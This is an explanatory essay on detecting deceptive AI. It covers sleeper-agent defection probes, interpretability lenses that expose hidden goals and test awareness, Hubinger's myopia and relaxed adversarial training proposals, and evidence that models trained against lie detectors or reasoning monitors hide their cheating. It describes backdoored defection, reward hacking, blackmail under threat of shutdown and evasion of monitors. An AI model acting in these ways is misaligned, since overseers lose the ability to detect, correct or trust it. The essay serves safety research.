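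Although this pair of texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, the probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would cause defection scored higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3 per cent of the time. The same approach worked on models with other triggers and another planted behaviour, and found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the planted behaviour.

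The test may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, although most did poorly. In the middle layers, one of the strongest differences between the model's activations on coding questions was between cases where it would defect and cases where it would not. Anthropic acknowledged that planting the behaviour might have caused this difference, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might not show it. Critics have since claimed that such probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

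Even a very good probe would raise many false alarms if defection were rare. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of the dangerous prompts and 1 per cent of the safe ones, and one prompt in a million is dangerous. For every dangerous prompt it catches, it also flags about 10,000 safe ones.

The probe also has a more basic limitation for relaxed adversarial training. It separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from prompts without it, so developers could use it to detect when the model was about to defect. But it did not reveal from prompts that said 2023 that the model had a trigger. A similar probe on the RSA-2048 model might detect nothing until someone supplied the factors.

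### Reading words the model has not said

A sign of a hidden goal that is always present would be more useful, because an overseer could see it on ordinary inputs. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model with a hidden goal and tested whether teams of auditors with different levels of access could find it. They had trained the model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to exploit those biases without telling users.

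In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic returned to this model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's current activations make it more likely to say, now or later. They calculate it as follows:

1. For a chosen layer, work out how a small change to each activation would alter the activations in the final layer, at the same point in the text and all later points.
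2. Average these effects over a thousand texts, which gives a matrix J.
3. Multiply the activations h at that layer by J, then apply the model's usual final step, which turns activations into a score for every word or part of a word.
4. Read the words with the highest scores.

The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to talk about from what it is about to say. For instance, when the model has to give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens shows "spider", although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered six instead of eight, so the lens had found something the model was using to reason.

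In the model with the hidden goal, Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words just before the model answered. The words appeared consistently, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a version trained without the goal. An older lens that skips the averaging step found neither word.

This is closer to what Christiano's aliens needed, because the sign was visible while the model was doing ordinary work. But the researchers already knew the goal and chose the words "reward" and "bias" accordingly. Most of the other words in the list were harmless, such as "assistant" and "chat", and an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have ignored the two that mattered.

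A further test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned more generally. The researchers compared four versions: one with ordinary training, one that had also read documents about cheating, one trained further on coding tasks until it cheated, and that last version after safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and looked for words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply. The ordinary version showed almost none, while the other three showed many. Safety training reduced the signal but did not remove it, and the model still misbehaved on coding tasks where it worked more independently.

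Two details make the result harder to use. The signal was already strong in the version that had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet on the coding tasks that taught it to cheat. The signal may have been an early warning, or may partly have reflected the documents' subject matter. The lens also showed no signal in any version on requests that did not involve coding, so an overseer would still have had to choose the right kind of input.

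### A belief that keeps the model honest

The nearest experimental parallel to the alien example is a test in which an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. As it read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the directions for a set of words associated with being tested. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

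So the model's good behaviour depended partly on a belief about its situation, and the researchers could see that belief without first making the model misbehave. The belief wasn't the only cause, since the model still refused in 93 per cent of runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The researchers also found the belief in a scenario designed to tempt the model, and an overseer looking for every belief on which good behaviour depends would have to search much more widely.

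Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens can reveal every dangerous plan. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single entries in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some readings make no sense. After subtracting what random directions would explain, the patterns it identifies never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

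The processing that the lens doesn't capture seems to be mostly routine. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when researchers removed the lens's most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This gives Christiano's argument some support, since a malign plan that the model has to work out afresh would probably pass through the part the lens can read. A well-practised bad habit or a simple check for a trigger might not. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, but the evidence about hidden goals comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

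### Internal evidence in system cards

By 2026, Anthropic was also using interpretability to assess models before release. In April it published a system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, describes the main tool as a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a layer's activations into a limited number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers labelled features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and calculated which had influenced the model's output.

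Anthropic also applied the tool during training. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled the model's training transcripts and flagged them using features for deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. This fits Christiano's argument for watching a model on its training data, but the system could flag only concepts for which researchers had found a feature.

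Failure-First, an outside research project that analysed the card, reports that internal readings showed awareness of evaluation in 7.6 per cent of the turns in Anthropic's audit. This shows that the written output alone is not enough, but the figure cannot be taken as the true rate. Nobody has an independent record of which turns involved such awareness, so the turns that the readings missed cannot be counted.

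In another card, Anthropic included sections on suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested and on estimating how often it recognised a test without writing that it had. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 again described using probes to monitor for signs of concerning reasoning. A critic of the later card for Opus 4.8 pointed out that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. This is a mild form of Hubinger's recursion problem, and it could arise even if none of the models were deceptive.

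### Interpretive access

Hubinger's overseer needs enough interpretive access to predict how the model would behave in situations it has never encountered. The 2024 probe relied on weaker access, since its builders had to read the activations and choose a revealing question but did not have to understand the rest of the network. The Jacobian lens and the sparse autoencoder come closer to what the overseer needs because they attach words or concepts to internal patterns, but they cover only part of what a model computes.

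These studies provide some of the knowledge on Hubinger's list, including signs of a hidden objective and of beliefs that affect a decision. They reveal much less about how a model would behave in other circumstances. For example, the lens could show that a model was disposed to cheat on coding tasks, but not every condition under which it would cheat. An overseer that knows a model has a hidden goal can reject it without knowing what triggers it. To approve a model because the tools found no hidden goal, the overseer has to know that they would have found one if it were there.

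## Checking an acceptability condition throughout training

A deceptive model has a reason to defeat any tool that could expose it, so an overseer that waits for deception to appear may act too late. Hubinger proposed that developers instead check for something simpler, a condition that every model has to break before it can become deceptive. They would start with a weak model that meets the condition and keep checking as training makes it more capable. If the model begins to break the condition, they can correct it while it is still honest.

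Hubinger calls the condition an acceptability predicate, meaning a yes-or-no property of the model itself. Checking it doesn't require the overseer to forecast which inputs will arise in deployment, as using pseudo-inputs does. Hubinger did not expect the method to work on a model that was already deceptive. In one online exchange, he said that anyone who has to judge whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost. A critic in the exchange thought this was probably false unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, because developers could train a detector for that task. But the critic agreed that watching the model throughout training would probably make the guarantee much stronger.

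### Myopia

Around 2020, Hubinger's leading candidate for the acceptability condition was myopia. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard rather than for the output's consequences. The standard could be, for example, how close an answer is to the one a certain group of people would give.

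Myopia should rule out deception because a deceptive model gives something up now to gain something later. The agent in the grid example held back for two runs so it could pursue its own goal on the other three. An agent with the same goal that cared only about the current run would gain nothing by waiting. It would pursue the goal at once, and training would correct it.

A myopic model will still follow its fixed standard even if that standard is bad. The condition also depends on how far ahead the model is allowed to care about reward. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded at the end of each shift for the number of parcels it has moved. To do well, it has to care about later steps in the same shift, so developers can only require that it ignore later shifts. Hubinger calls this per-episode myopia. He thought it could be much harder to verify than per-step myopia because it may be a less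 natural way for a model to behave.

### Who checks, and when

Hubinger's overview compares eleven complete schemes for training advanced AI. He warns that their inventors might describe them differently. These five show the main ways to use a check:

| Proposal | Who checks | When | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | People | After training, before release | Discard the model, then fix the method or change it |
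| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A person helped by an earlier version of the model | Whenever the model gets a new target to imitate | Fix the problem or change the method |
| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | A person helped by the model | Throughout training | Adjust the weights to lower the estimated risk |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | A person helped by the model | Throughout training | Adjust the weights to lower the estimated risk |
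| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | A person without the model's help | During training | Use the finding as training feedback, or discard the model |

In the reinforcement learning proposal, agents learn in a shared environment that rewards cooperation, honesty and obedience to instructions, much as evolution favoured cooperation among people. This could still go wrong, because an agent may follow instructions only to gain resources, or agents may cooperate with one another but not with us. People therefore search the finished model for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, compares this to a mulligan, a golfer's free second attempt, because developers can throw the model away and start again.

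Hubinger thought such a check could plausibly catch a model with a simple wrong goal, such as seeking red things instead of doors. He doubted it would catch a deceptive model, because the tools would have to work even on a model that was trying to trick them. He concluded that developers would probably need to build the checks into training.

Imitative amplification moves the checks earlier. The model learns to imitate the answers of a person who consults it. Repeating this without limit would produce what Christiano calls HCH, in effect an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Each time the model gets a new target to imitate, a person helped by an earlier version checks the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, or for a loss of myopia.

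The overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model has learned to imitate. But the model can become stronger than those targets if it finds a more compact way to do what they do, and the scheme has to allow this to keep its compute use practical. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. A good model may also never pass the check, because learning to imitate doesn't make a model easy to understand.

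Relaxed adversarial training makes the check part of the loss. The model learns both to imitate the amplified person and to lower that person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If this works, every update steers the model away from deception, so nobody has to catch deception afterwards. The model is also more likely to pass the check, because it is trained to pass. But the scheme may need far more of the overseer's time, and the model may become harder to interpret without becoming any safer.

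In approval-based amplification, the model learns to give answers that the amplified person approves of. It can offer ideas that no person would have thought of. The model receives approval for each answer immediately, so the objective is compatible with myopia. But the objective also rewards fooling the person. Hubinger worried that the model might hide facts during oversight, or make its internals more obscure if the person's approval depended on inspecting them. He also thought that a model trained to help the person might make that person a better overseer.

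Narrow reward modelling keeps an agent to one kind of task. A person rates the agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. The agent also learns to halt when a situation looks too different from its training. The person inspects both models, checking, for example, that the reward model isn't searching for plans and that the agent is myopic. This avoids the recursion problem because the inspection doesn't rely on help from the model being inspected, but the person has to understand both models unaided.

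### When approval implies safety

In a research agenda written around 2020, Hubinger stated more formally what a check has to achieve. Let S mean that a model is safe, in the sense of not being catastrophic. Let A mean that it meets the acceptability condition, and O that the overseer thinks it does. Hubinger makes two basic demands:

- **Acceptability:** if A is true, S is true.
- **Oversight:** if S and O are both true, A is true.

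Three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations. These demands exclude three of them and leave five kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Safe (S) | Acceptable (A) | Approved (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer-disallowed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptability-disallowed | Yes | No | No |
| Detectably catastrophic | No | No | No |
| Undetectably catastrophic | No | No | Yes |

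The last row shows that approval alone does not imply safety. The oversight demand applies only to models that are already safe, so using it to prove that a finished model is safe would be circular. Hubinger left this gap on purpose because closing it would have required assuming an overseer that no deceptive model could trick, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could provide one.

Developers therefore need another reason to believe that the model is safe, and Hubinger looks for it in the model's history. He adds three demands on the path that training takes:

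- **Safe initialisation:** the model is not catastrophic when training starts.
- **Buffer:** no single update can turn an effective model into a catastrophic one. The model has to pass through a stage at which it is still safe but the overseer disapproves.
- **Oversight gradient:** at that stage, training leads back to an effective model and not on to a catastrophic one.

The model starts out safe. If it is effective, the next update cannot make it catastrophic, and if it is in the buffer, further training makes it effective again. It therefore never becomes catastrophic, and any model the overseer approves is both safe and acceptable.

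The argument is valid, but each of its requirements could go unmet. A small change to the weights can cause a large change in how a model works, so a single update might carry the model across the buffer. If the overseer checks only once every N updates, the buffer has to be at least N updates wide. Because training uses random samples of data, Hubinger hoped only that updates would nearly always move the model in the right direction.

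The buffer may also seem reliable until it disappears. Early in training, a model that begins to deceive will probably do it badly, and the overseer will notice. Developers may conclude that they will always get a warning. But a more capable model might hide its deception from the start, and the overseer would then approve of the model throughout.

Hubinger counts even detectable deception as a failure of the method, because training changes the model in whatever way most improves the overseer's opinion of it. For a model that is bad at deceiving, that may mean getting better at it. The overseer would then stop detecting deception, just as it would if training had removed the deception.

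Safe initialisation seems easy to satisfy if a network starts with random weights, because a model needs some understanding of its training before it can deceive its trainers. The assumption is stronger if developers start with a pretrained language model and add the checks only when they begin to make it safe. Developers now build most AI assistants from such models, so the checks would have to cover the earlier training too.

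The method also has to produce useful models. Hubinger asks that the best effective model perform nearly as well as the best safe model of any kind, and that the check not make training much harder. A wider buffer gives more warning but makes these requirements harder to meet, because it excludes more safe models. If the condition describes exactly how the model should work, developers can never train a model more capable than one they could have specified themselves, which removes the reason to use machine learning.

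### Training a model to pass the check

The main objection is that a model trained on a check will learn to pass it. One reader of Hubinger's work considered adding the acceptability condition to the loss in a training process that would otherwise produce a misaligned model. The model might come to meet the condition, but if it didn't, training would have made its bad behaviour harder to detect.

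Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but he replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, while it isn't trying to trick anyone. The danger at that stage is that gradient descent will find a model that passes the overseer's test without meeting the condition. This is ordinary overfitting, which he thought researchers could solve. He hoped that a condition as simple as myopia would leave little room for it.

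Overfitting needs no intent, as a small example shows. Suppose a model's concern for later steps is the sum of two activations, h1 and h2, and the overseer's tool reads only h1. The task goes best when the sum is 2, and the overseer penalises any reading other than zero. The loss is

(h1 + h2 − 2)² + h1²

At first h1 is 2 and h2 is 0. The penalty lowers h1, and the task then raises h2 to compensate. Training settles at h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, where the loss is zero. The tool reads zero, although the model gives later steps as much weight as before.

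In Hubinger's terms, this model may still be safe, but it is unacceptable, and the overseer approves of it anyway. The oversight demand assumes that such models do not arise. Hubinger explains in his reply why the problem may be easier than outwitting a deceptive model, but the guarantee still fails if developers do not solve the problem.

The example also suggests two remedies. If the tool measured the whole sum, the model could no longer satisfy the overseer without giving up some performance on the task. If the task did not reward concern for later steps, training would not push h2 up. The second remedy is a reason to combine myopia checks with objectives such as imitation, which score each answer separately. Hubinger warned that training for long-term reward could push a model strongly away from myopia. Developers who want agents to carry out long projects usually train them on later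 results, so the myopia check would work against the rest of the training.

*Deep deceptiveness* questions whether developers can find the early signs at all. It imagines developers who have trained a young AI system against every hint of deceptiveness. The system still learns general ways to take advantage of useful facts, and one such fact is that deceiving its developers would help it reach its goals. It may eventually exploit that fact by combining general skills, none of which looks deceptive on its own.

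This is a strong objection to training against signs of deception. It is weaker against a myopia check, because a system that looks for any fact that would advance its long-term goals is already non-myopic. But that description also fits many of the agents that people want to build. An overseer that rejected them all might prevent deception but lose most of the method's usefulness.

### What happened when researchers trained on checks

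Training on human approval can reward deception, because it may be easier for a model to convince a user that it has solved a task than to solve it. The talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment that tested whether adding a lie detector to training would prevent this. The models became overwhelmingly honest when the detector was highly accurate, but more than 80 per cent of their responses became deceptive when it was poor.

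The detector's accuracy helps determine whether training rewards lying. Suppose a lie earns one point more than an honest answer if the detector misses it, and one point less if the detector catches it. Lying then earns more on average than honesty when the detector catches fewer than half of all lies. If a caught lie instead earns nine points less, lying earns more only when the detector catches fewer than one in ten.

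A large penalty can therefore make up for a weak detector if the detector's misses are random, but not if it always misses a certain kind of lie, because training can teach the model to tell only that kind. A detector that catches 95 per cent of ordinary lies may catch hardly any of the lies that remain after training.

Researchers have seen a similar effect with written reasoning. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. When they penalised those statements during training, the model stopped writing them but went on cheating.

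Both results support the objection, since training on a flawed check can leave developers worse off than using it only to observe. They also fit Hubinger's description of the problem as overfitting. A task that rewards bad behaviour and a check that misses some of it are enough to produce such results, even if the model has no long-term plan to deceive its trainers. The honest models in the lie-detector experiment show that training on a check can succeed if the check is good enough.

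Developers have to know how good a check of the acceptability condition is after a model has been trained to pass it. They could keep a second check out of training, provided that it did not miss the same failures as the first. If the two checks began to disagree, the developers would know that the model was learning to pass the first without meeting the condition.

These experiments also do not test the central part of Hubinger's proposal. The researchers looked for lies or for thoughts about cheating, which are bad behaviour or direct evidence of it. Hubinger wanted to check a condition that precedes bad behaviour, and to start before the model became deceptive. A fair test would enforce a condition such as myopia from the beginning of training, in a setting that otherwise produces deceptive models.

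### Treating a failure as a near miss

Christiano advises developers to treat a detected failure as a near miss rather than train it away. When two aircraft almost collide, investigators look for the cause even though nobody was hurt. Developers who found a deceptive model would likewise ask how their method had produced it.

Suppose a training method produces a good model 10 per cent of the time. Good models always pass the check, and bad ones pass 5 per cent of the time. If the developers train one model and give up if it fails, they have a 4.5 per cent chance of releasing a bad model. If they repeat the same method until a model passes, the chance rises to 31 per cent. Most runs produce bad models, so even though few of these pass, they make up a large share of the models that do.

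Training directly on the check could be even worse. If it made bad models pass half the time and changed nothing else, 82 per cent of the models that passed would be bad. If the developers instead found the cause of the failures, switched to a method that produced good models half the time, and repeated it until a model passed, the chance that this model was bad would be only 4.8 per cent.

Participants in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog drew the same distinction between trying different approaches until one passes and training against a detector by gradient descent. One thought a detector might be robust enough for the first use but would probably be less effective for the second. The calculation suggests that even the first use has a drawback, which grows with the share of bad models the method produces.

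*Monitoring for deceptive alignment* recommends that developers who find deception switch to a substantially different way of building AI, whose risk of deception is as independent as possible of the old method's. A small adjustment to the old method might remove the sign of deception they noticed without removing its cause. For example, if training on human feedback often led to deception, they might instead chain together several prompts to a model trained only to predict text.

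In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger suggested that developers could also reduce the remaining risk by training several models and acting only on outputs that all of them agree on. One acceptable model would then be enough to block an unacceptable action. If each model that passed the check had an independent 31 per cent chance of being unacceptable, the chance that three such models were all unacceptable would be about 3 per cent. But models trained by the same process are likely to share faults, and Hubinger accepted that making them independent might be difficult.

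The near-miss rule is compatible with relaxed adversarial training if developers train away only early violations, such as a loss of myopia in a model that is still honest, and stop when they find deception. Otherwise the two seem to conflict, because relaxed adversarial training uses every failed check as a training signal. Hubinger's formal argument supports treating early violations and deception differently, because it relies on training inside the buffer and gives no guarantee once a model is catastrophic.

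The overseer may not be able to tell which case it faces. It disapproves of three of the five kinds of model in the table, and one of those three is already catastrophic. Before training on a failure, developers would need separate evidence that the failing model is still honest. The safest approach would be to keep the source of that evidence out of training too.

Early signs of deception can also be hard to interpret when developers see no deception itself. Jermyn (2022) argued in *Smoke without fire is scary* that seeing precursors such as non-myopia or self-awareness, but suspiciously no deception, is evidence of deception. A reader objected that the claim, put this way, seemed to violate a law of probability.

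The objection is right about the direction of the evidence. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models with these precursors are deceptive, and that 15 of the 20 hide it. Among the 95 models that show no deception, 15 are deceptive, or about 16 per cent. A clean result therefore lowers the risk, but only from 20 to about 16 per cent, so Jermyn is still right in practice that the lack of visible deception is poor grounds for confidence once the precursors are present.

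Choosing the right precursor is a further problem. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* found that tests for supposed precursors of scheming did not predict results on tests of scheming itself very well. Hubinger's approach needs a condition that deceptive models must break, not just a skill that tends to accompany scheming, so this finding does not refute it. But the finding is a reason not to trust a precursor just because it sounds plausible.

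### How often developers would need to look inside

All eleven of Hubinger's proposals require someone to look inside a model, and five of them use relaxed adversarial training. In debate, for instance, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and each can win by exposing dangerous thinking inside the other. Training them to do this is hard because examples of caught deception seem to require deceptive models, which the developers are trying not to create. Microscope AI, which uses a purely predictive model, needs tools for looking inside the model both to rule out search and to extract what the model knows.

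The proposals differ greatly in how often they need to inspect the model. Suppose training takes a million updates and an amplified model gets a new target every 10,000. The reinforcement learning proposal would need one inspection, at the end. Intermittent oversight would need 100. Relaxed adversarial training would need a million if the overseer's estimate contributed to every update, so a program would have to do nearly all of the inspections.

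An overseer with access to the weights can compute a penalty and train on it, but needs interpretive access to know that the penalty measures myopia. The overseer has to establish that the model gives no weight to later consequences anywhere in its computation. An activation that represents the future does not show that the model is non-myopic, because a myopic model may also need to predict the future to answer a question about it, so the overseer has to see how the model uses that prediction.

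*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* proposes that developers demonstrate how well they understand a model, with a standard that rises with the model's capabilities. It also notes that there was no clear example of anyone understanding a model well enough to catch its dangerous failures. Hubinger's approach requires less understanding because it checks for one simple property in a model that is not yet deceptive. But the check must be repeated throughout training, and each result must be reliable even though the model is learning from it.
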